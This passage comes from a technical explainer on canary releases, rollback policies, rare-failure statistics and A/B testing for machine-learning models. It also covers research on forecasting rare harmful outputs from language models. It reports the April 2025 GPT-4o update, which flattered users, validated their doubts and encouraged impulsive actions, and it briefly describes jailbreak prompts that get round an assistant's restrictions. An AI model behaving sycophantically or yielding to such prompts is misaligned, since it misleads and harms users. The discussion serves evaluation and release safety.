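The faulty version may also have contaminated the next version's training data. Alenezi points out that systems which influence their own future training data can amplify their biases. Suppose version 42 wrongly declined most purchases from small online shops during its canary. Those payments have no outcomes to show whether they were fraudulent. If the training program drops them, the next model will see fewer genuine purchases from such shops. If it labels every declined payment as fraud, the next model will learn the mistake. The issuer can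 limit the damage by storing the version number with each decision, so that engineers can later find and exclude the affected records.

The restored model may also be out of date. The issuer trained version 42 because fraud had changed since version 41, so rolling back reintroduces version 41's weaknesses. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback in credit, healthcare or fraud detection can do this silently, and they recommend keeping a person in the escalation path.

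### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy for choosing among these responses. Their software retrains a model only when a detector reports drift, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it alerts the operators and keeps the current model.

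A retrained model first receives a fifth of the traffic until 300 of its cases have labels. It then receives all the traffic for another 600 labelled cases, while the old model continues in shadow. The software rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if the inputs look corrupt, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. The last rule doesn't depend on the old model's accuracy, so it can detect a bad new model even when the old one is also bad. The software also rolls back if labels stop arriving, rather than promoting a model it couldn't evaluate.

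This policy sometimes did worse than simpler ones, although the researchers had expected it to at least match them everywhere. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained often and released immediately scored highest. The full policy beat drift-triggered retraining, scheduled retraining and no retraining on four of the 13 data streams, but only when one retraining was penalized as heavily as dozens or hundreds of wrong predictions.

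The researchers added the canary to drift-triggered retraining and changed nothing else. The result agreed with what they found when they removed it from the full policy. With each retraining counted as one wrong prediction, the canary lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one. It rejected many new models that would have been improvements, with up to 57 rollbacks per run on some streams. The worst temporary drop in accuracy was smaller with the canary on six streams, so it did not consistently protect against bad periods either.

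The researchers also tested the policy on subtly corrupted data, in which some values had changed units and others were missing. This resembles the issuer's mix-up of cents and euros. After the corruption, poor accuracy led to rollbacks, as designed, in 22 of 30 runs. The policy still scored about 8% lower than drift-triggered retraining with immediate release, partly because its own conditions made it retrain on fewer labelled examples.

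The policy did retrain less often before any real change had occurred, at between an eighth and a third of the rate of drift-triggered retraining. It also handled recovery well after a rollback caused by corrupt inputs, blocking retraining only until the inputs had been clean for 200 cases in a row. The researchers compared this rule with a fixed waiting period on a stream they had built for the purpose, after an earlier test failed to exercise the mechanism. In all 30 runs, only the fixed wait was still blocking retraining when real drift arrived. Accuracy was 67.0% with the flexible rule and 62.5% with the fixed wait.

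These experiments simulated canaries on stored tables of data, so they don't show that a card issuer should drop its canary. They do show two problems that an issuer would also face. First, a few hundred cases from one period may not represent the next ten thousand, however precisely the software measures them. Second, each stage has to wait for labels, and in the experiments the two stages delayed every update by 3,700 cases. On a stream whose pattern reversed every 2,253 cases, the policy did worse than never retraining in 25 of 30 runs.

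Because labels take ten days to arrive, a two-stage canary of this kind would take more than 20 days, and the issuer would have trained two more versions by then. The issuer could move faster by using health metrics and decline rates for the first stage and waiting for labels only in the second. But a fast, stable scorer that made wrong predictions would then reach the second stage unnoticed, so the issuer would have to keep that stage small as well.

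## How much traffic does a canary need to reveal a rare, severe failure?

A canary can miss even an obvious failure, because its small share of traffic may not include a single instance. Suppose a bank's chat assistant handles 10 million requests a day, and a new version shows customers somebody else's account details once in every million replies. A 1% canary handles 100,000 requests a day, so the bank can expect one leak every ten days. If the canary runs for only one day, the chance that a leak occurs during it is less than 10%.

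### The rule of three

Suppose each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* requests all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with *n* clean requests, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result, 3/*n*, is an upper 95% confidence limit. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations without a death or complication.

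A canary has to handle about 3/*p* requests to have a 95% chance of encountering, at least once, a failure that occurs at rate *p*.

| Failure rate | Requests needed | Time in a 1% canary | Time in full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8 years | 30 days |

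The bank therefore needs to run the canary for 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing its leak, while a full release would produce about ten leaks a day. After one clean day in the canary, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 300 leaks a day after full release.

Few teams can wait 30 days. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, and notes that a team releasing daily then can't run each canary for a week.

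As with the card issuer's wrongful declines, the canary reduces the number of leaks during the rollback, but not the number that occur before the first one is discovered.

The bank might tolerate one leak a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, it would need three years without a leak at full traffic, or 300 years in a canary that receives 1% of traffic.

### Failures that nobody notices

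The example so far assumes that the bank notices every leak, but a customer who sees a stranger's balance may close the window without complaining. If monitoring catches only one leak in ten, it catches one per ten million replies, and the wait rises to 300 days. In that time, the canary would leak about 30 customers' details, and the bank would know about three of those leaks.

More generally, if monitoring recognises a fraction *d* of failures, the upper limit after *n* apparently clean requests is 3/(*nd*). Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Drug-safety analysts may multiply the number of reported cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting, according to *Aspects to consider in causality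 assessment of safety signals*. Multiplying zero cases by ten still gives zero, so after a clean canary the bank has to apply the factor to the upper limit instead.

The bank can estimate *d* by planting known leaks in a test copy of the assistant and counting how many its monitoring catches. The estimate will probably be too high, because engineers tend to plant the kinds of leak they have already thought of.

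A clean canary also gives weaker evidence about small groups of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If one request in 1,000 is in Welsh, a canary of three million requests includes only 3,000 Welsh ones. The upper limit on the failure rate for Welsh speakers is one in 1,000 requests, a thousand times the limit for all customers.

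### A commoner fault

The same canary can detect more common faults within days. Suppose the old version fails to answer 1 request in 10,000 and the new version 2 in 10,000. A single failure no longer shows that the new version is worse, because the old version fails too, so the engineers have to compare the two failure rates.

They choose a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. They also choose a *statistical power* of 80%, the probability that the test detects a difference of this size if it exists. A standard approximation for the number of requests in each group is:

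*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 235,000. The canary handles that many requests in under three days, and about 47 of them would fail, compared with 24 in a control group of the same size. But the bank's control group is 99 times larger than the canary, so the canary would need somewhat fewer requests.

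### When requests are not independent

Both calculations treat every request as an independent draw from the traffic the model will eventually receive, but real requests are clustered by customer. Suppose the bank has a million customers who each send ten requests a day, and it puts 10,000 of them in the canary. After 30 days the canary has handled three million requests, but all from the same 10,000 people. If the leak depends on something about the customer's account, such as a recent merger with another account, the bank has tested 10,000 accounts 300 times each. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 accounts, or 300 affected customers after full release. Running the canary longer with the same customers would not lower this limit. Adding new customers would, but it would also expose more people to the new version.

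Netflix uses the device as the experimental unit in its canary tests, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). Similarly, the bank could count customers instead of requests.

No amount of canary traffic will reveal a failure if none of that traffic can trigger it. For example, if the leak affects only customers with a foreign address and the bank runs its canary in one domestic region, the failure rate there is zero. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour is also unlikely to reveal them.

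A canary may also miss failures that adversaries trigger only after the full release. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, warn that rare harmful inputs can become much more likely when people choose them deliberately, as with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Suppose one odd phrasing makes the assistant leak details in one attempt out of 100, but nobody in the canary uses it. If someone posts it online after the full release and 1,000 people each try it once that afternoon, the bank can expect ten leaks.

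### Looking at the results every day

Engineers usually check a test's results before its planned end. This is harmless under a rule such as "stop at the first leak, and pass after three million clean requests", because extra checks can't turn a leak into a clean run. It causes trouble when they compare two error rates, because the measured difference fluctuates randomly. An ordinary test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at one planned check, and each extra check increases the overall chance of one.

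Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, observed developers at Netflix repeatedly testing for differences as data arrived. To simulate the effect, they generated 100 pairs of data streams with no real difference between them and tested each pair after every new observation, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. A *sequential test*, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the set level however often the data are checked, raised none.

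Netflix's test compares whole distributions. One of its metrics is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The average delay can stay the same while very long delays, which matter most to people with slow connections, become more common. The software therefore estimates the share of videos that started within each possible delay, and puts a margin of error, or *confidence band*, around the estimates.

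An ordinary 95% band is reliable only at one chosen sample size. For a band that is reliable at every sample size, statisticians can divide the 5% error allowance among successive checks of the data, giving about 3% to the first, 0.8% to the second and 0.3% to the third. The shares shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than 5%, however long the test runs. Lindon and colleagues use a tighter formula with the same guarantee. At 10,000 observations, it gives a margin of about plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary band. Checking at any time therefore requires roughly four times as much data for the same precision.

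The software ends the test and reports a difference if the bands for the old and new versions separate at any point. It also ends the test if the bands become narrow enough to rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developers set beforehand, and it then accepts the new version as similar enough.

In one Netflix canary, this method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on some devices. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose to publish these two cases, and its service has an enormous flow of data, so a smaller service should expect longer waits. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models* reports that canary tests at a streaming company finish sooner with regression adjustment, which uses other information about each device to remove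 predictable variation.

Rare events still take a long time to detect. The Netflix method for event counts compares the times between events and assumes that their underlying rate is steady. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is likely to fail in a long canary on a rarely used device. Lindon and Malek developed sequential tests for error counts that allow the rate to vary. One way to do this is to look only at which group each error comes from. If the bank's two versions are equally reliable, an error at any time of day has a 1% chance of coming from the canary that receives 1% of traffic.

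None of these tests reduces the 3/*p* requests needed to reveal a rare failure. Under the second stopping rule, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the software could accept a version that delays one video in 1,000 by a minute.

### Testing where failures are likely

If ordinary traffic contains too few failures, engineers can run a *targeted stress test*, in which they guess what triggers the failure and send many requests that contain that trigger. Suppose the assistant's leaks all involve recently merged accounts, which make up one request in 10,000, and it leaks in 1% of those requests. The overall rate is still one in a million, but 300 requests about merged accounts give a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Ordinary traffic would need three million requests to give the same chance.

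This works only if the engineers think of merged accounts. Generated requests may also fail to reproduce the live system's conditions. Google says artificial traffic is good at exercising all of the code but poor at recreating the states of a running system, such as the contents of its caches.

Even well-chosen tests can require large samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a hypothetical regulator who relies on tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. The regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. The paper describes 915 tests as comfortably achievable in current practice,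 but not 92,097.

*Importance sampling* uses targeted tests to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic. Engineers test suspicious inputs more often than they naturally occur, then give each result less weight to compensate. For example, if the bank ran 10,000 tests, half of them about merged accounts, it would see about 50 leaks. Merged accounts are 0.01% of real traffic but 50% of the tests, so each leak counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a leak. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. Seeing 50 leaks in ordinary traffic would take about 50 million requests.

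If ordinary accounts leak just as many details in total, but for a different reason, the other 5,000 tests would almost certainly miss these leaks, and the estimate would be half the true rate.

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on very small language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method they compared could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling beat ordinary sampling and tended to beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal scores. But it has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, so it is likely to fail when those are hard to find. A single word or fragment is also a much simpler target than an account leak,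 which can take many forms and extend over a whole reply.

A bank that can't guess the trigger may still know which failures would be worst. It can then run a *severity-weighted replay*, which reruns stored requests and includes more of those where a mistake would do great harm. If ten days of logs contain 100 million requests, and 100,000 of them concern large transfers, the bank can replay all 100,000 on the new version, with a stand-in for the payment system. A clean result gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 100,000 large transfers, or 3 such failures per 100 million requests of all kinds. The canary would need almost three years to establish the same limit.

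A person or an automatic checker must judge the 100,000 replies, and if the checker misses half of the failures, the upper limit doubles. The logs contain only customers' past requests, so a replay doesn't protect against a new kind of request. It also doesn't protect against a severe failure in a category the bank considered harmless.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model's replies are usually partly random, so a request that produced a safe reply today might produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, predict failures that have not yet happened by estimating each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour. This distinguishes a query that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in a billion,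 even if a single attempt at each looks equally safe.

The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. The score there gives a forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

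The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory predicts that the upper tail of many distributions will have roughly this shape.

Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

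The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller test that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the reply had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten, but it required sampling each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times.

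The method would suit the bank's leak if many requests each had a small chance of causing it. It would not help with a fault that always happens for merged accounts and never for others. Unless the test queries included a merged account, every elicitation probability would be zero, so the method would have no tail to extrapolate from.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test set. A month of the bank's full traffic contains 3,000 times as many queries as one day of the canary, so forecasting one from the other would go beyond that range.

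Later work has extended the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and reports a reliable match. This is a much easier task, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its behaviour on a small set of tasks predicts its worst behaviour on a larger set well. This could make a gate more informative, although the model may still fail too often to release.

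Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using real queries in place of the test set, which can also reveal changes in what people ask. The bank could begin during the canary by rerunning 10,000 of each day's requests 100 times each. That would add a million model calls a day, a tenth of the assistant's daily traffic, but the bank could make fewer calls by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest.

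## When do online experiments justify replacing the current model?

A successful canary release shows that a new scoring model runs without obvious trouble. To replace the current model (the champion), a company also needs evidence that the new one (the challenger) makes better decisions. Lenders and card issuers get this evidence by using each model to decide real cases for a separate group of customers.

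### Champion and challenger at a lender

A lender might receive 10,000 loan applications a month, of which the champion approves 6,000. The challenger would also approve 6,000, but it would refuse 500 applicants the champion approves and accept 500 the champion refuses. The lender's past data show how the first 500 repaid, because they received loans. It has no repayment record for the other 500, who are the new risk in switching to the challenger.

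In the *selective labels* problem, past decisions determine which cases have labels. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can guess from the outcomes of approved applicants who look similar on paper, a method credit analysts call *reject inference*. But a loan officer may have approved those people for a good reason that is missing from the data.

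Random assignment lets a lender compare the current model (the champion) with a proposed replacement (the challenger) without knowing what refused applicants would have done. The lender sends half of the month's applicants to each model and compares profit per applicant, counting a refusal as zero. Suppose a repaid loan earns €300, a default costs €3,000, and each model approves 3,000 of its 5,000 applicants. If 120 of the champion's borrowers default and 105 of the challenger's do, the champion earns about €101 per applicant and the challenger about €111. The lender needs more applicants than this, because two equally good models would differ by at least 15 defaults about 30% of the time. It also has to wait for the loans to run, which can take a year or more.

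The test doesn't measure how many good customers both models turn away. To find out, the lender could approve a random 1% of the 4,000 applicants it would normally refuse, and count each of these 40 people as 100 in the analysis. If 15% of them defaulted, the lender would lose about €7,800 a month, and six people would have debts they couldn't repay. A card issuer can do the same more cheaply by approving a few small payments that its scorer would decline.

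Companies often give the new model only a tenth of the cases, to limit the damage if it is bad. A 10/90 split takes almost three times as long as an even split to reach the same precision.

### How many users does a test need?

A/B tests are also routine outside lending. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in *Introduction and Motivation* that companies such as Airbnb, Netflix and Microsoft each run thousands to tens of thousands of them a year.

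The sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates in a canary also applies to online experiments. Suppose 1% of the issuer's cardholders have a genuine payment declined each month. To detect a drop to 0.95%, with the same 80% power and 5% significance level, the issuer needs about 610,000 cardholders in each group.

Small tests can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a change. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, re-examined a published claim that rounded buttons attract 55% more clicks than square ones. The original test had 919 visits. With the same power and significance level, it would have needed over 516,000 users per version to detect a 2% improvement, and improvements from a single change are typically below 1%. Three new tests, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically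 significant. A significant result from a test as small as the original is almost bound to be an exaggeration, because only a difference far larger than the likely true effect can reach significance.

### A rule for promotion

A team that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the challenger. The issuer could avoid this by signing a rule like the following before the test starts.

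| Part | The issuer's rule |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | Fraud losses per cardholder must fall significantly |
| Guardrails | The share of cardholders with a genuine payment declined may rise by at most 0.05 percentage points; calls to customer service may rise by at most 2% |
| Minimum duration | Four whole weeks, plus ten days for labels to arrive |
| Conflicts | The champion stays unless every part passes; the team may extend an unclear test once, to a date and threshold fixed in advance |

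A *guardrail metric* is one that the challenger need not improve but must not damage. The limits in the table are *non-inferiority margins*, the largest losses the issuer will tolerate. The challenger passes only if the confidence interval excludes losses larger than the margin. If the interval for the change in wrongly declined cardholders runs from −0.02 to +0.04 points, the challenger passes. If it runs from −0.03 to +0.07, the challenger fails, even though the test found no significant harm. Without this requirement, a team could pass any guardrail by running a test too small to detect harm.

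Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe Spotify's decision rule. At least one success metric must improve, and every guardrail metric must pass its non-inferiority test. No metric may get significantly worse, even within its non-inferiority margin. The experiment must also pass quality checks, including a comparison of group sizes. If users were split evenly but the data show 48% in the challenger group and 52% in the champion group, the new version may be crashing on some phones and losing those users from the data.

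Each extra guardrail makes it harder to promote a good challenger. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a challenger that harms none of them will pass all ten less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by designing each test for higher power. With one success metric and ten guardrails, each test needs about 98% power for the whole decision to have 80%, which takes more than twice as much traffic.

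The minimum duration should cover whole weeks, because people shop differently at weekends. A fixed end date also prevents the team from stopping when the results happen to look good, although a sequential test can allow earlier stopping.

Small losses can add up over repeated promotions. If each new model loses 1% on a guardrail metric, and the test's margin allows that loss, 20 promotions could lower the metric by 18% without any test failing. The issuer can detect this by comparing each challenger with an old baseline as well as the current champion.

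*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster process at the video company Kuaishou. A system built on a language model proposed recommendation strategies and used the A/B results to propose the next version. It finished five rounds in eight days, and the last strategy raised sales by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for one that engineers had tuned over 14 days. Human experts could stop strategies that endangered the system, but they did not judge the benefits. The paper reports positive changes on all four guardrails, but all four confidence intervals include zero. All four guardrails would pass a test that allowed a decline of up to 0.5%, but two would fail if the limit were 0.3%. No round lasted longer than two days, so the winning strategy had not been tested for a full week. Picking the best of five strategies also tends to inflate the measured gain.

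### Why do offline gains vanish?

Most challengers reach an online test because they did well on stored data. The first neural network that Airbnb launched in its search made no difference to bookings, according to *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019). Later versions increased bookings, but more attempts failed than succeeded. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper on models at the travel site Booking.com, concludes that a model's performance is not the same as business performance.

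Online experiments are needed partly because the offline score measures something slightly different from what the company wants. A scorer can catch more frauds in the holdout but save no extra money if the additional frauds are small. Stored data and shadow runs also contain no responses to recommendations that only the new model would have made.

The website Daily Dose of DS lists two further reasons from the Booking.com paper. *Value saturation* means the existing model has already captured most of the available benefit. *Segment saturation* means the old and new models agree about almost everyone. If they differ on 1% of cases and the new one does 10% better there, the overall gain is only 0.1%, which few tests could detect.

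Offline results are still useful for choosing what to test. At Kuaishou, a language model's pre-launch ratings of strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with the online results, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation in those results.

### How many wins are false?

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published estimates of how often tested ideas really improve a company's main metric. The median estimate is 10%. The paper then uses Bayes' rule to work out how many apparent wins are false.

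Out of 1,000 challengers, suppose 100 are truly better than the champion and the rest make no difference. A test with 80% power detects 80 of the 100. A two-sided 5% test gives a false win 2.5% of the time, so about 22.5 of the other 900 also appear to win. The share of false wins is:

(0.025 × 0.9) / (0.025 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 22%

With 80% power and a 2.5% false positive rate, a win multiplies the odds that a challenger is better by 0.8/0.025, or 32, so a win is strong evidence. False wins are still common because good challengers are rare. Lower power makes false wins a larger share of all wins because fewer good challengers win.

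| Organisation | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge that companies count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates. The figures also cover many kinds of product changes, so an issuer that retrains a scorer weekly should estimate its success rate from its own record.

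Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports that about 12% of experiments win on their primary metric at a 10% significance level, which is looser than the usual 5%. If those tests had 80% power and 5% of useless changes won by chance, only about 9% of the changes were real improvements, and more than a third of the wins were false positives.

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimated the false discovery rate from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. At 5% significance, between 18% and 25% of the significant results came from changes with no effect. These figures include apparent losses as well as wins, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the 22%, but they suggest that it is realistic.

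The issuer could reduce false wins to 5% of wins by lowering the one-sided significance threshold from 2.5% to about 0.5%, which would require roughly 50% more traffic. It could instead repeat every winning test and promote only the challengers that win twice. Fewer than one false winner would pass the second test, but so would only 64 of the 80 true winners, and the issuer would lose the other 16.

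How much a false win matters depends on the cost of switching. Kohavi (2024), in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, notes that in a well-powered test a false win is usually a change with almost no effect, not a harmful one. Replacing one scorer with an equally good one costs the issuer little if the new one is no harder to maintain. The measured gains will still add up to more than the actual gain, so Bing, Microsoft's search engine, deducted 20% from them.

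### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, after offline tests and A/B tests gave encouraging results. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account of the model's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), attributed it to training that had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), also examined the decision to launch.

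The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None had explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to choose between the metrics and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

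The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

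User preference alone is not a sufficient reason to promote a model. In one case, users preferred the challenger in an A/B test, but OpenAI still had to withdraw it. The test metrics included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was poor evidence that the training had gone right.

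OpenAI may have measured user preference too briefly and among too few people to find the problem, since users' feedback after the release helped to trigger the rollback. OpenAI didn't publish the test's size, duration or results, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer test would have shown that users disliked the update. But some people might go on preferring a chatbot that endorses their worst ideas, so a longer test would help only if it measured what happened to users as well as what they liked.

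Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers, whose work it nicknamed "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). It is hard to judge from one failure how much weight the testers' impressions deserve, because OpenAI hasn't said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

### Effects that a test can miss

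An advantage measured in a test of a few weeks can fade, because users may click on something because it is new, and fraudsters need time to learn what a new scorer overlooks. Kohavi accepts that such effects occur, but says the worry proved mostly overblown when his teams repeated tests of features whose benefits they expected to fade. Those were website features, which users had no reason to work against. An issuer can check for fading by leaving a small random group of cardholders on the old model for some months after the promotion, though that group may suffer more fraud.

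A/B tests also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Suppose the challenger blocks a criminal gang's stolen cards, and the gang switches to cards still scored by the champion. Losses fall in one group and rise in the other, so the difference between the groups overstates the challenger's benefit during the test. After full release, the gang has no champion-scored cards to switch to, and the actual saving could be larger or smaller than the measured difference.

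*Interference*, in which the model given to one group of users affects another group's results, is common where users share a limited resource. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes Meta's advertising system, which runs thousands of experiments at once and contains feedback loops between the stages that choose and price advertisements. If a new model spends an advertiser's budget faster, less money remains for users on the old model, which makes the old model look worse than it is. A company can reduce interference by assigning whole regions to one model or the other, but comparing 20 regions gives a much less precise result than comparing a million separate users.

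Metrics miss some harms because nobody thought to measure them or because they fall on people outside the experiment. The issuer assigns cardholders to models and measures only what happens to cardholders. A challenger that often declines payments to small new shops could therefore pass every guardrail in the issuer's table, even though the shops lose sales when customers buy elsewhere.

### Are experiments better than opinion?

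Kohavi, who ran experimentation at Microsoft and now teaches it, replies to critics that the alternatives to online experiments are worse. The 10% median success rate is for ideas that people had already ranked highly enough to build, which is a poor record for expert judgement. He draws a comparison with medicine, where a 1938 US regulation left physicians to judge which drugs were suitable, but by 1970 regulators had concluded that physicians could not reliably tell effective drugs from useless ones. Microsoft releases hundreds of new Office features a month behind A/B tests, which lets the company find and switch off a feature that passed ordinary quality checks but increases crashes.

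This reply is convincing for outcomes that are frequent, quick and easy to count, such as crashes, purchases and declined payments. A fraud analyst reading scores could not tell that one model declines 0.05% fewer cardholders than another. But an experiment doesn't settle what to measure, which Kohavi himself calls a hard problem. In the GPT-4o case, the testers had noticed something the metrics did not cover.

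The issuer can therefore let a named reviewer block a challenger that has passed every metric, but not let them promote one that has failed. It will lose some real improvements this way. To estimate how many, it could record each veto and its reason, and test some of the blocked challengers for longer when the objection doesn't concern safety.

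## What happens to a fixed test when many candidates are screened against it?

An online experiment can take weeks, so a company with hundreds of candidates has to use stored data to choose a few to test. If it scores every candidate on the same holdout and picks the highest scorer, that score will usually be higher than the candidate's true performance, because the top score among many tends to reflect luck as well as quality.

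Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates on a holdout of 10,000 items. Each candidate's true accuracy (its accuracy on all items of this kind) is exactly 90%, and the candidates make their errors independently. The standard error of each measured accuracy, the typical size of its random error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 91%. A gate that requires a score significantly above 90%, at a one-sided 5% level, will pass about 50 of the candidates, although all 1,000 are equally accurate.

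Picking a lucky candidate does no harm when all of them are equally good. Screening helps if they differ, but by less than the scores suggest. If the candidates' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score will be about 1.4 points above the average, and about half of that lead will reflect higher true accuracy.

For the card issuer, the number of frauds in the holdout matters more than the number of payments. A holdout of a million payments includes only about 1,730 frauds. If a scorer catches 80% of frauds, the standard error of that figure is about one percentage point, so the best of 300 equally good scorers would appear to catch almost 83%.

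### Candidates that make the same mistakes

These calculations assume independent errors, but models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same items. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) compared five well-known image classifiers that different groups had developed over several years. Whether the models' first answer was correct differed on at most 25% of the test images. Candidates from a single automated search are likely to differ less.

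Suppose two candidates are both 90% accurate, and on 2% of the items one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then 0.14 points, compared with 0.42 if their errors were independent. If all 1,000 candidates are this similar, the best will score about 0.3 points too high instead of one point.

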